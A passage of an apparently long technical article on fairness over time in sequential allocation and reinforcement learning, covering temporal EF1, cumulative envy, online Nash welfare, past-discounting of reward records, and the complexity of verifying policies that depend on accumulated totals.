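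Even with this knowledge, the condition can make the final division less equal. Suppose three goods arrive in turn, worth 1, 1 and 2 to both Ana and Ben. The agent could give Ben the first two and Ana the third, so that each has a total of 2. But after two rounds, Ana would have nothing and Ben would have two goods, so she would envy him even if one of his goods were ignored. Temporal EF1 therefore requires the agent to split the first two goods, and whoever gets the third ends with 3 while the other has 1.

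*Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) shows that temporal EF1 guarantees everyone at least $1/n$ of their maximin share after every round, and that no better guarantee is possible. A person's maximin share is the most they could secure by dividing the goods into $n$ bundles and taking the worst one. In the example, the person with 1 unit has a maximin share of 2, so they have exactly half of it.

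Temporal EF1 can also conflict with efficiency. Suppose Ana values the first two of four goods at 2 each and the last two at 3 each, and Ben's values are the reverse. Temporal EF1 forces the agent to split each pair, so both people end up with 5. Both would end up with 6 if Ben took the first two goods and Ana the last two, but temporal EF1 rules this out because Ben would have two goods before Ana had any.

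For two people, an allocation that satisfies temporal EF1 always exists, and an algorithm can find one quickly. With three or more people, it may not exist, and Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Even for two people, it is NP-hard to decide whether such an allocation can also maximise a p-mean, including Nash welfare and the utilitarian sum. For the sum, the difficulty comes from requiring fairness along the way, since giving each good to whoever values it most would otherwise maximise it.

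A simple rule works when goods come in only two types, such as cakes and tarts. The agent can hand out cakes in the order Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben and tarts in the order Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana. Elkind and colleagues show that this satisfies temporal EF1, and the same idea works for more people. The agent only has to remember who is next for each type and doesn't need to know what will arrive.

Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, study households in which $n$ people each do one of $n$ chores a day and agree on which chores are better. If everyone does each chore once in $n$ days, their totals are equal at the end, but the order affects how fair the allocation is before then. Suppose four people each move down one place in the ranking every day, and whoever was last moves to the top. After two days, one person has done the two best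 chores and another has done the two worst.

Their strongest condition requires that after $t$ days, for every number $j$ up to $t$, everyone has had at least $j$ chores from the best $jn/t$ (rounded up). With four people, anyone in the bottom half on the first day must therefore be in the top half on the second. A schedule that meets this condition keeps everyone within one item of a proportional share after every day, however much better one chore is than the next. Such schedules exist for up to 11 people, but not for 12 or for any number above 108. (The abstract includes 12, but the paper proves that 12 is impossible.)

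An agent could minimise the total unfairness over all rounds instead of requiring fairness after each one. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (Goldberg, Robinson and Teh, 2026) measures this total by adding up the largest envy between any two people after each round. Its example has many small goods worth 99 in total, followed by one good worth 100. The table gives the results for 100 small goods and two people with identical values.

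| Allocation | Envy at the end | Cumulative envy |
|---|---|---|
| All small goods to Ana, the large one to Ben | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| Small goods in turn, then the large one to either | 100 | 149.5 |

An agent that minimises cumulative envy would reject the first allocation, even though it leaves people almost equal at the end. That makes sense if people use up each good as it arrives. But if they keep the goods, the second allocation leaves one person permanently far behind, and cumulative envy includes this inequality for only one round because the process then stops.

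This objective is also hard to optimise. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee cumulative envy within any constant factor of the minimum, even if everyone has the same values. Goldberg and colleagues give a dynamic program for cases with a fixed number of people and moderate whole-number values. The number of people is in the exponent of its running time, as with planning for Nash welfare.

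### When nobody knows what comes next

An agent rarely knows how people will value the goods in future rounds. Suppose Ana values today's indivisible good at 5 and Ben values it at 4. If tomorrow's good is worth 9 to Ana and 1 to Ben, Ben should get today's good and Ana tomorrow's, for totals of (9,4). If tomorrow's values are reversed, Ana should get today's good and Ben tomorrow's, for totals of (5,9). An agent that gives today's good to Ana in the first case can reach at best (5,1), which has a Nash welfare of 2.2 instead of 6.

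Splitting divisible goods equally every period limits such losses without any memory or foresight. Each of $N$ people gets exactly $1/N$ of the value they place on all the goods together, so the Nash welfare is always at least $1/N$ of the best possible. This is a worst-case guarantee for the same per-period rule that looked wasteful in the opening example.

Without further information, no rule can guarantee much more. Suppose everyone values the first good equally. Somebody gets at most $1/N$ of it, and that person turns out to want nothing that arrives later. The next good is worth vastly more to the remaining $N-1$ people, one of whom gets at most $1/(N-1)$ of it and then also wants nothing more, and so on. With hindsight, the agent should have given each good entirely to the person who dropped out after it. Compared with that division, people lose factors of at least about $N$, $N-1$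 and so on down to 1, so Nash welfare falls by a factor of about

$$(N!)^{1/N}\approx\frac Ne .$$

For 100 people, the factor is about 38.

*Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent a prediction of how much each person would value all the goods together. This protects the agent from the trap because the first person to drop out has a tiny predicted total, from which the agent can infer that the first good may be that person's only chance.

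With accurate predictions, their algorithm loses a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of people, and also only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The guarantee remains logarithmic even when the predictions are very inaccurate. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better, even with perfect predictions of the totals, because the agent still doesn't know when each person's valuable goods will arrive. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) began the study of the problem without predictions.

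Similar limits apply to envy. Goldberg and colleagues describe a result in which an adversary sees every past decision before choosing the value of the next good. Even with two people, the adversary can make envy after $m$ goods grow almost as fast as $\sqrt m$, whatever the agent does. Giving each good to a random person does nearly as well as any rule against such an adversary, so a record of past decisions is of little use. The record is more useful under ordinary conditions. With 100 identical goods, for example, taking turns keeps the gap between two people at one good or less, while coin tosses leave an average gap of about eight.

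### Waiting and leaving

Two people can receive equal totals even if one of them waits a long time for a turn. If Ana has the car for the first six months of the year and Ben has it for the last six, their totals match at the end of December, but Ben has to wait until July for his first turn.

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measures both total rewards and turn-taking in a game where two to ten learning agents repeatedly compete for a jar of honey. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets the full reward. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. With three or more agents, the average total reward was more than 92% of the highest agent's total, which looked fair, but the agents took turns less regularly than agents that moved at random.

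*The Coordination Gap* (2026), by the same researchers, let the agents observe who had won the previous round, but this didn't reliably solve the problem. On one measure of turn-taking, five agents scored 76% below the random ones and ten scored 10% below. The learning algorithm was deliberately simple, so these results are better evidence of what totals can hide than of what agents can learn.

Judging fairness by totals also relies on everyone staying until later rounds make up for earlier ones. Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014) point out that users of real computing systems arrive and depart. In the opening example, Ana has 9 and Ben has nothing after the first round, and Ben is never compensated if the process ends there.

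A known risk of ending early doesn't justify splitting every good equally. Suppose the process ends after the first round with probability $q$. Giving each good to whoever values it most has an expected Nash welfare of $9(1-q)$, while equal splits have $5(1-q)+1.5q$. The first plan is better unless $q$ exceeds about 73%. At $q=50\%$, the plans' expected Nash welfare is 4.5 and 3.25, and the agent can reach 4.74 by giving Ben about 9% of the first good in case the process ends early.

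But the agent may not know the risk, and the person who is ahead may have a reason to leave. The strength of the case for a per-round guarantee then depends on what those who wait have given up. Suppose teams 1 and 2 in the computing example leave before the third round. Team 3 never recovers its two loans, but it had no use for those units when it lent them. It still has its own machine, so it ends with one unit, just as it would have alone. Ben's case for a guarantee is stronger because he gave up a share of a good that he wanted.

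A floor in every round can protect people like Ben at a cost the designer can calculate. If the agent guarantees each person a fraction $\alpha$ of an equal share in every round, and divides the rest to maximise the Nash welfare of the totals, Ana and Ben each end with

$$9\left(1-\frac\alpha2\right)+\frac\alpha2=9-4\alpha .$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, Ben receives 10% of the first good whatever happens next, and each person ends with 8.2 if the second good arrives. Full equality in each round would leave each with only 5. The floor limits how much anyone has to give up in one round, so it also limits their loss if later rounds don't compensate them.

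## What must a deployed agent measure and remember?

An agent can even out people's totals only if it has a record of what each person has received, and it needs that record for as long as it runs. An ordinary agent with a single additive reward needs rewards only while it learns, so its engineers can switch the reward signal off once its policy and environment no longer change. Vamplew and Foale point out that engineers can't do this when the policy depends on accumulated rewards. The agent still needs every new reward after it stops learning, or its record goes out of date.

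Calculating rewards after deployment is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the program that calculated them during training is still available. It is harder for robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes, open doors or handle fluids use extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to calculate the rewards. An ordinary robot doesn't need this equipment after training, but a robot that balances several objectives by their totals may. If the equipment then breaks, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even if it can still see its surroundings. For the household assistant, the reward is how much Ana and Ben enjoy their desserts, so they would have to keep rating the desserts for as long as they use the assistant.

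### Replacing measurements with a model

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model to predict the reward vector from the state, action and next state. Engineers can record the true rewards during training and fit the model to them. This is easier than inferring rewards from human preferences, as developers of generative AI often do.

A perfect model predicts the reward exactly if the state, action and next state determine it. If the reward is partly random, the model predicts only its average, which can mislead the agent. Vamplew and Foale show this by adding a safe option to the gift problem, again with egalitarian welfare. At the start, the agent can either let chance decide who gets the first 4 units and then choose who gets the second 4, or take a path that always ends with (3,3).

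| Rewards in training | Rewards after training | Choice at the start | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Random gift | 4 |
| True | Model's average | Random gift | 2 |
| Model's average | Model's average | Safe path | 3 |

In the middle row, the agent chooses the random gift because it has learned to make up for the imbalance afterwards. But the model outputs (2,2) no matter who got the gift. The agent never saw this record in training, and whatever it does next is wrong half the time.

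The proposed remedy is to fit the reward model first and then train the agent on the model's rewards. In this example, the agent expects the random gift to lead to totals of (6,2) or (2,6), with a welfare of 2, so it takes the safe path.

The remedy can fail if the model's rewards also determine the agent's score in training. Suppose the run ended right after the random gift. The model's totals would be (2,2), a welfare of 2, but the true welfare would always be 0. The agent would then choose the gift over a sure (1,1). Engineers can avoid this by giving the policy the model's totals but scoring each training run by the true totals. Vamplew and Foale point to methods for this kind of problem in research on agents that have extra information only during training.

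An agent whose sensors sometimes fail faces a similar choice. If it observes the first gift with probability $q$, the random gift has an expected welfare of $4q+2(1-q)$, which exceeds the safe path's 3 only if $q$ is above one half.

A model's errors can also add up. Suppose the assistant's model values every tart at 5, but Ben has grown tired of tarts and gets only 4.5 from each. After 100 cakes and 100 tarts, the assistant's record shows a tie, but Ben is 50 units behind.

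When the objective is the welfare of expected returns, Vamplew and Foale cite earlier work that recommends recording expected rewards instead of actual ones. This can hurt an agent that isn't allowed to randomize its actions. In the original gift problem, it would record (2,2) in every run, so it would do no better than an agent without memory.

### Several agents, one set of totals

Suppose two separate agents hand out the two gifts. The second agent has given nothing yet, so its own record is empty and expected welfare is 2. If the first agent tells it who got the first gift, welfare rises to 4. If that message arrives only with probability $m$, expected welfare is $2+2m$.

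Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, study teams of agents in this position. They consider fairness between objectives and define welfare as the product of the team's returns in each run. In one example, a group of power plants should supply every district of a city adequately each day, not just on average.

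They extend the training method that Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé used for the fishing problem. Each agent chooses actions from its own observations and the team's accumulated return, and adjusts its policy after a run according to the welfare of the team's total. After training, however, an agent may not know what the others have achieved. Chouaki and colleagues therefore let the agents estimate the total:

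1. Each agent adds up the reward vectors that it has earned itself.
2. Agents within observation range of each other exchange their current totals.
3. Each agent adds the latest totals it has heard to its own, and its policy uses the sum.

If rewards are never negative, this estimate may be too low but never too high, because an agent that has moved out of range may have earned more since.

In one test of the method with the true team total, three agents delivered goods to three types of household, and each agent could serve three households. Multiplying the numbers of households served of each type gives 27 for an even split and 24 for the next best split, (4,3,2). The trained agents averaged about 25, and Chouaki and colleagues conclude that the policies must be fair. This average shows only that at least a third of the runs were perfectly balanced, since the others could have scored up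 to 24.

They tested the messages on a task in which two agents gather three kinds of resource and the rewards are random. Agents that exchanged totals did better than agents with no record of rewards, but worse than agents that knew the team's true total. The comparison didn't include agents that remember only their own rewards, so it doesn't show how much the messages added. The method also requires a way to divide the reward among the agents. In another of their tasks, walking robots carry a package together, and it isn't obvious how much of the distance to credit to each robot.

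Agents can avoid sending messages if each one balances its own deliveries, since equal totals from each agent add up to equal totals overall. But this can waste effort when, for example, one robot works near Ana's house and another near Ben's. Each would have to cross town to serve both people, whereas robots that share their totals could mostly stay where they are.

### How often should fairness be checked?

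What an agent must remember also depends on when the designer checks for fairness. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. In one, A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B gets the same in each of the last two. In the other, both get 10,000 a month. Each country has received 40,000 doses by the end of the four months under either plan, but under the first, people in B wait two months for any vaccine.

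They distinguish four kinds of fairness, all based on the status vector, which here contains each country's total so far:

- **Long-term fairness** applies the welfare function to the totals at the end.
- **Periodic fairness** applies to the totals after every $p$ steps.
- **Anytime fairness** applies to the totals after every step.
- **Bounded fairness** applies whenever some condition holds, such as after every million doses.

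The table also includes a plan that alternates between the countries. The score is the lower of the two countries' totals at each check, summed over all checks, in thousands of doses.

| Monthly shipments | Check at the end | Check every two months | Check every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to A, A, B, B | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 to A, B, A, B | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 to each country | 40 | 60 | 100 |

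With checks every two months, the organisers can send larger, alternating shipments without lowering the score. Adding up the checks also rewards early delivery, because a dose that arrives in the first month can count at all four monthly checks. COVAX, the international Covid vaccine programme, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm accounted for past deliveries.

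In this example, the agent needs the totals for all four kinds of fairness. For periodic fairness, it also needs a counter that restarts every $p$ steps, and for bounded fairness, it also needs whatever the condition depends on, such as the number of doses since the last check. If the score is a sum over checks, the agent can treat the welfare at each check as an ordinary reward and needn't remember earlier checks. If the score is the worst result at any check, the agent also has to remember the lowest value so far.

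Another option is to let a person's disadvantage at one time offset their advantage at another. Alamdari and colleagues subtract the average total from each person's total at every step, add up each person's differences over time, and penalise the squares of these sums. Suppose Ana and Ben receive four identical doughnuts, one at a time. If they alternate, starting with Ana, she is half a doughnut above average after the first and third doughnuts and never below, so her sum is 1 and Ben's is −1. If Ana gets the first and last doughnuts and Ben gets the middle two, both sums are 0. To plan for this objective, the agent has to store these running sums as well as the totals.

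*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the same framework to AI systems that serve people with conflicting preferences. In its example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, a check counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of restaurant, and the final score is the product of all these counts. If one friend never gets their preferred type in the first ten dinners, the score is zero whatever the assistant books later.

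The record can also cover groups. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People (2026)* describes a proportional standard, under which a group that makes up a given share of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that share of decisions. Group totals take less memory than individual records, but they can't show whether the same members lose out every time.

### Learning from totals that never occurred

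An agent that remembers more has more situations to learn about. Alamdari and colleagues' FairQCM algorithm addresses this by using each experience to learn about several possible records. Suppose the totals are (10,0), the assistant buys a tart, and the shelf is restocked the following week. The shelf would have changed in the same way if the totals had been (0,10) or (5,5). The algorithm can calculate the new totals and welfare for those cases, so it adds those cases to its training data.

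The version that stores values in a table provably converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The algorithm has to choose the imaginary totals before it sees the result of an action. If it added extra cases only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

Their main experiment simulates a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut is wasted if the server offers it to someone who isn't there. The reward at each step is the sum of $\ln(1+\text{doughnuts so far})$ over the customers, or 0 if the doughnut is wasted.

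Over ten runs, FairQCM reached higher welfare than networks that received the full totals, only the gaps between totals, or totals that reset to zero whenever they were equal. It also beat a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. FairQCM used the same full totals as the first of these networks, so its advantage over that network came from how it trained. Its training batches were also 32 times as large, so the experiment shows that FairQCM learns more from the same number of doughnuts, but doesn't show whether it learns more from the same amount of computation.

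In another experiment, a bank lends to four people in two groups whose initial chances of repaying are 0.5 and 0.9. The reward is higher when the groups have received similar numbers of loans, and the bank must make a profit of at least 10%. FairQCM had the best fairness scores, and all the methods met the profit target. But the record counts only how many loans each group received, not whether they were repaid. Each default lowers the borrower's credit score, so a group can receive its full share of loans and still end up worse off.

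### Letting the past fade

None of this stops the totals from growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the agent gradually forget old rewards. If $Z_i$ is the record for person $i$ and $r_i$ is their new reward, the update is

$$Z_i\leftarrow\gamma_p Z_i+r_i ,$$

where $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma_p=1$ the agent remembers everything, which they call perfect recall. At $\gamma_p=0$ it considers only the current step, which they call instantaneous fairness.

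An agent that makes each round as fair as possible can favour the same person indefinitely. Suppose Ana values a cake at 0.2 and Ben values it at 0.3, and both value a doughnut at 0.5. If one of each arrives in every round, an agent that maximises the lower of the two rewards in that round always gives Ana the doughnut and Ben the cake. After 100 rounds, she has 50 units of value and he has 30.

With $\gamma_p$ below 1, the record can't grow without limit. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then

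$$Z_i\le r_{\max}\,(1+\gamma_p+\gamma_p^2+\dots)=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}.$$

If desserts are worth at most 5 and $\gamma_p=0.9$, the limit is 50, however long the assistant runs. On a grid of width 1, each person has about 50 possible records, compared with about 50,000 after 10,000 weeks of perfect recall. For ten people, there are still about $10^{17}$ combinations of records.

An agent can also keep its record small without forgetting, by storing only the gaps between people's totals. These gaps are enough for egalitarian and Gini welfare, and a fair policy usually keeps them small. Kumar and Yeoh compare their method with storing full totals, not with storing gaps.

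Past-discounting also changes the objective. If last week's cake was worth 5 at the time, ordinary discounting with $\gamma=0.9$ makes it worth 5.56 in today's units, whereas past-discounting with $\gamma_p=0.9$ makes it worth 4.5. The proportional-fair scheduler for mobile phones also discounts the past, since its running averages give less weight to older data.

Kumar and Yeoh tested their method on a simulation with ten people and two indivisible resources per step. Two people always valued a resource between 0.8 and 1, while the others' values varied between 0 and 1. For each type of memory, they trained a network ten times for one million steps, with runs of 100 to 10,000 steps. They then measured inequality in the true, undiscounted totals.

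The agent without memory kept favouring the two advantaged people. The agent with perfect recall did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the agent without memory. Agents that gradually forgot could still learn fair policies in the longest runs. A decay factor of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, while egalitarian welfare required 0.99.

These results reflect how quickly an agent learns. One million steps contain 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that some weaker agents seemed to be catching up near the end of training.

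The reward may also have put perfect recall at a disadvantage under Nash welfare. It weighted the value of the resources handed out by 0.1 and the change in the logarithm of Nash welfare by 0.9. An extra unit for someone with a recorded total of $z$ therefore adds 0.1 for efficiency and about $0.9/z$ for fairness. With perfect recall, $z$ soon exceeds 9 and efficiency counts for more than fairness, but with $\gamma_p=0.9$, $z$ never exceeds 10, so the fairness term never falls much below 0.09. This weighting can't explain the result for egalitarian welfare, where perfect recall also failed in long runs.

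The simulation also suits a short memory because the same two people have the advantage throughout, so recent rewards show who is ahead overall. If the advantage ended halfway through, an agent with a short memory would soon stop compensating the others for it.

### What forgetting gives up

Kumar and Yeoh argue that perfect recall can overcompensate when someone arrives late. In their example, one person accumulates rewards alone for ten steps before another joins. Suppose Ana has a cake every week for ten weeks, and then Ben moves in. From then on, the assistant buys either a cake for Ana or a tart for Ben each week, depending on who has the lower record of past rewards. The table shows how many tarts Ben gets before Ana's next cake. The half-life, $\ln\tfrac12/\ln\gamma_p$, is the time it takes for a past reward to count half as much.

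| $\gamma_p$ | Half-life in weeks | Tarts in a row for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At $\gamma_p=0.9$, the assistant alternates after Ben's five tarts, so Ana's true total stays 25 to 30 units ahead.

That may be fair if Ben lived elsewhere during the first ten weeks. But the record would be the same if he had lived there all along and the assistant had ignored him, and then he would have a much stronger claim to all ten tarts. Forgetting weakens his claim equally in both cases. A designer who wants to treat the two cases differently can set Ben's record to Ana's 50 units when he moves in and keep full totals from then on.

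Whether that is right depends on why people start out unequal. Ben may have gone without desserts in his previous home, and a household might want to make up for that. In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study how to divide indivisible items among people who start with different levels of utility. They propose a fairness condition that some allocation always satisfies, and an efficient turn-taking algorithm that finds such an allocation.

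Kumar and Yeoh support forgetting with psychological research finding that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. But this doesn't show that an agent should forget on someone else's behalf. Ana has more reason than Ben to want the agent to have a short memory. Kumar and Yeoh themselves say that full recall is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where addressing historical disparities is important.

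How long a reward's effects last is a better guide to how long the memory should be. Last year's cakes make little difference to anyone now, but a child who went to an underfunded school may be at a disadvantage for decades. With an annual factor of 0.9, a shortfall from 20 years ago would count for 12% as much as it did at first. If engineers choose $\gamma_p$ to make training easier, they also decide how quickly past shortfalls lose weight.

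## What does memory do to verification?

Before an agent starts dividing things among people, its designer may want proof that it will treat them as intended. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems that come with such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The result can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

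The guarantee also depends on how reliable the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy with a proof for $n$ steps should meet the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, this bound is 95% over a year of weekly purchases but only 59% over ten years. A plan that makes up for today's inequality many years later therefore needs a very accurate model.

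They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. "Expected Nash welfare is at least 5" and "nobody is ever more than 10 units ahead" could meet this requirement, but "maximise Nash welfare" does not.

People may disagree about such limits, and Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally settle them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this question. ARIA (2024) asked for ways to help diverse groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks. In the grant notice for *Safeguarded AI*, the programme behind this call, ARIA also asked for bargaining solutions to irreconcilable differences between stakeholders. The programme's page announces funding for six teams. Nash welfare began as a bargaining solution, so a specification from such a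 process could well contain a nonlinear function of people's totals.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities and leaves no choices open. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, describe how a policy and its environment form such a chain once its states include the policy's memory. If the memory consists of people's totals and a clock, the verifier can build the chain as follows:

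1. It starts from an augmented state $(s,\mathbf R,t)$, where $t$ counts the steps already taken.
2. It looks up the probability $\pi(a\mid s,\mathbf R,t)$ that the policy takes each action $a$.
3. For each action and possible next state $s'$, it adds a transition to $(s',\mathbf R+\mathbf r(s,a),t+1)$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s,\mathbf R,t)\,T(s,a,s')$.
4. It repeats this from every new augmented state until the run ends.

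For any function $\varphi$ of the final totals, the verifier then works backward from the horizon $H$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_H(s,\mathbf R)&=\varphi(\mathbf R),\\
f_t(s,\mathbf R)&=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s,\mathbf R,t)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,f_{t+1}\bigl(s',\mathbf R+\mathbf r(s,a)\bigr).
\end{aligned}
$$

If $\varphi$ is the welfare function, the result is expected welfare. If $\varphi$ is 1 when the totals meet some condition and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability of meeting it. The verifier averages over actions instead of maximising over them, as a planner would, because the policy is already fixed.

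Suppose the household assistant shops for three weeks, starting with a stocked shelf. It buys for whichever of Ana and Ben has had less, and buys cake if they have had the same amount.

| Final totals | Probability | Egalitarian welfare | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,5) | 0.81 | 5 | 7.07 |
| (6,6) | 0.18 | 6 | 6 |
| (7,2) | 0.01 | 2 | 3.74 |

The verifier can conclude that expected egalitarian welfare is 5.15, expected Nash welfare is 6.84, and both people end with at least 5 units in 99% of runs.

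These conclusions assume that the assistant's record is accurate. If the record can be wrong, the chain needs both the recorded totals, which determine what the assistant does, and the true totals, which determine how people fare. In the earlier example of a reward model that overvalued Ben's tarts, we would prove a tie from a chain with only the recorded totals, even though Ben was 50 units behind. The agent may also be unable to see the environment's full state. *Multi-Cost-Bounded Reachability Analysis of POMDPs*, by Bork, Katoen and colleagues, extends the method of adding accumulated costs to the state so that it covers such agents.

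### Why a short description can produce a huge chain

The chain can be far larger than the description of the problem. Suppose a run has 30 steps, and at each step a coin toss decides whether Ana receives a reward or nothing. The reward is 1 at the first step and doubles at each step, reaching $2^{29}$ at the last. Writing down all 30 rewards takes only 465 binary digits. But every sequence of tosses produces a different total, so Ana has about a billion possible totals at the end. Each extra binary digit lengthens the description only slightly but doubles the range of values a number can take.

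Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study how hard verification becomes when a problem's numbers are written in binary. They ask whether a single total that never decreases, such as a cost, meets a condition like "at most 1,000" with at least a given probability.

| Question | If no state can recur | If states can recur |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy that ignores the total meet the condition? | PP-complete | In PSPACE |
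| Does any policy meet the condition? | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

Solving a PP problem means deciding whether a fast randomised program accepts with probability at least one half, and PP includes all of NP. PSPACE problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of computer memory, and EXP problems in exponential time. An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas most hardness results, including the earlier ones about planning for Nash welfare, assume that P and NP differ. Deciding whether every policy meets the condition is as hard as deciding whether at least one does.

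*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) later showed that when the policy ignores the total and states can recur, the problem is probably easier than the hardest ones in PSPACE.

The difficulty in these results comes from counting, not from fairness between people, since there is only one total. In the coin-toss example with arbitrary rewards, checking whether Ana's total stays within a budget at least half of the time means checking whether at least half of all subsets of the rewards add up to no more than that budget.

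Even one budget can make memory useful. In an example from Haase and Kiefer, the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the budget is 5. The agent then chooses between a sure cost of 3 and an even chance of 1 or 6. It stays within budget three quarters of the time if it takes the sure cost after a 1 and the gamble after a 3, but only half of the time if it ignores the first cost.

The PP result extends to policies that use the totals, if the run has a fixed length and a computer can quickly calculate each action. A randomised program can simulate a run, update the totals as it goes and check the condition at the end.

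This suggests estimating probabilities by simulation instead of building the chain. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 independent simulated runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, however many people and totals there are. It is still hard to tell whether a probability is just above or below a threshold. Simulation also can't prove that something never happens, because 38,000 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of one in a million.

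### Limits on several totals

Randour and colleagues study specifications that set a threshold and a probability for each of several totals. When the thresholds are upper limits on nonnegative costs, all values above the largest limit $v$ can share an entry, so the product has at most about $|S|(v+2)^n$ states for $n$ totals. But a verifier checking a given policy can merge these values only if the policy also treats them alike. An assistant that buys for whoever has less distinguishes (60,70) from (70,60), even if both totals already exceed the specification's threshold.

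Setting a separate probability requirement for each person doesn't guarantee that both will have enough in the same run. In one example, each person's payoff must be at least one half with probability at least one half. A coin toss between (1,0) and (0,1) satisfies this, even though one person gets nothing in every run. A designer who wants every run to be fair should instead specify the probability that both people have enough.

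Randour and colleagues prove that when rewards can be negative as well as positive and runs have no length limit, no algorithm can always decide whether a policy meets such a specification. The result holds even with only four totals.

Checking a policy the designer has already chosen can also be undecidable when runs have no length limit, even if no reward is negative. Ana's lead over Ben can serve as a counter. The agent raises it by giving Ana a unit, lowers it by giving Ben one, and tests whether it is zero by comparing their totals. A second pair of people provides another counter, and two counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Whether the agent ever reaches a particular state can then depend on whether the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. If the policy were stationary, the verifier would only have to search a finite set of states.

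Discounting makes totals converge but doesn't make exact checks easy. Nobody knows an algorithm that can always decide whether some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a given discounted sum. Randour and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that can answer yes, no or unknown. It ignores everything after some distant step and rounds the totals. It answers "unknown" only when a threshold is within a chosen distance of what is achievable.

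### Safety claims that don't need the totals

Suppose Ben is allergic to nuts. If the shop's software lets the assistant choose only nut-free desserts, no purchase can contain nuts, whatever the assistant remembers. More generally, if every action allowed in a safe state leads only to safe states, a run that starts in a safe state stays safe. The verifier can prove this by checking each state and action once, without looking at the policy.

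A similar approach works if safety is a matter of probability. Suppose one cake in 10,000 and one tart in 20,000 contain traces of nuts, and the other desserts never do. The most dangerous policy buys cake whenever it can, so the risk over a year is at most 52/10,000, or 0.52%, for any policy.

The verifier can find the worst case in other environments by treating the first accident as a reward of 1 and calculating the highest expected reward. This reward is additive, so some clock-dependent policy is as dangerous as any policy with memory, and the calculation doesn't need people's totals. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends this idea to several properties, with an algorithm that finds the achievable trade-offs between their probabilities in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

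The worst case can overstate the risk. If the shelf were always stocked, an assistant that alternated between cake and tart would have a yearly risk of only about 0.39%. To prove this lower figure, the verifier has to track whatever the assistant uses to decide whose turn it is.

| Claim | What the verifier tracks |
|---|---|
| No available dessert contains nuts | The environment |
| No policy has a yearly accident risk above 1% | The environment and time |
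| Ben's yearly intake of an additive stays below a limit, whatever the policy | The environment, time and Ben's intake |
| Under this policy, Ana receives at least 40 units on average | The environment, time and everything the policy remembers |
| Under this policy, expected Nash welfare is at least 40 | The same, and everyone's total |

A policy that uses the totals can therefore make even a claim about Ana's average hard to check, although the average is linear. The claims about nuts also remain valid if the assistant's record of past rewards is wrong, because their proofs don't use that record.

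### Proving fairness with less work

Some claims about fairness need only the gap between people's totals. For two people,

$$\min(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12(R_1+R_2)-\tfrac12\,|R_1-R_2| .$$

The expected sum is an ordinary additive reward, so if the policy also uses only the gap, the verifier can calculate expected egalitarian welfare without storing either person's total. In the three-week example, the expected sum is 14.4 and the expected gap is 4.1, and half the difference is again 5.15. Ana is always either level with Ben or 5 units ahead, so there are only four combinations of shelf and gap, however long the run is. The gap alone isn't enough to calculate the probability that both people have at least 5 units.

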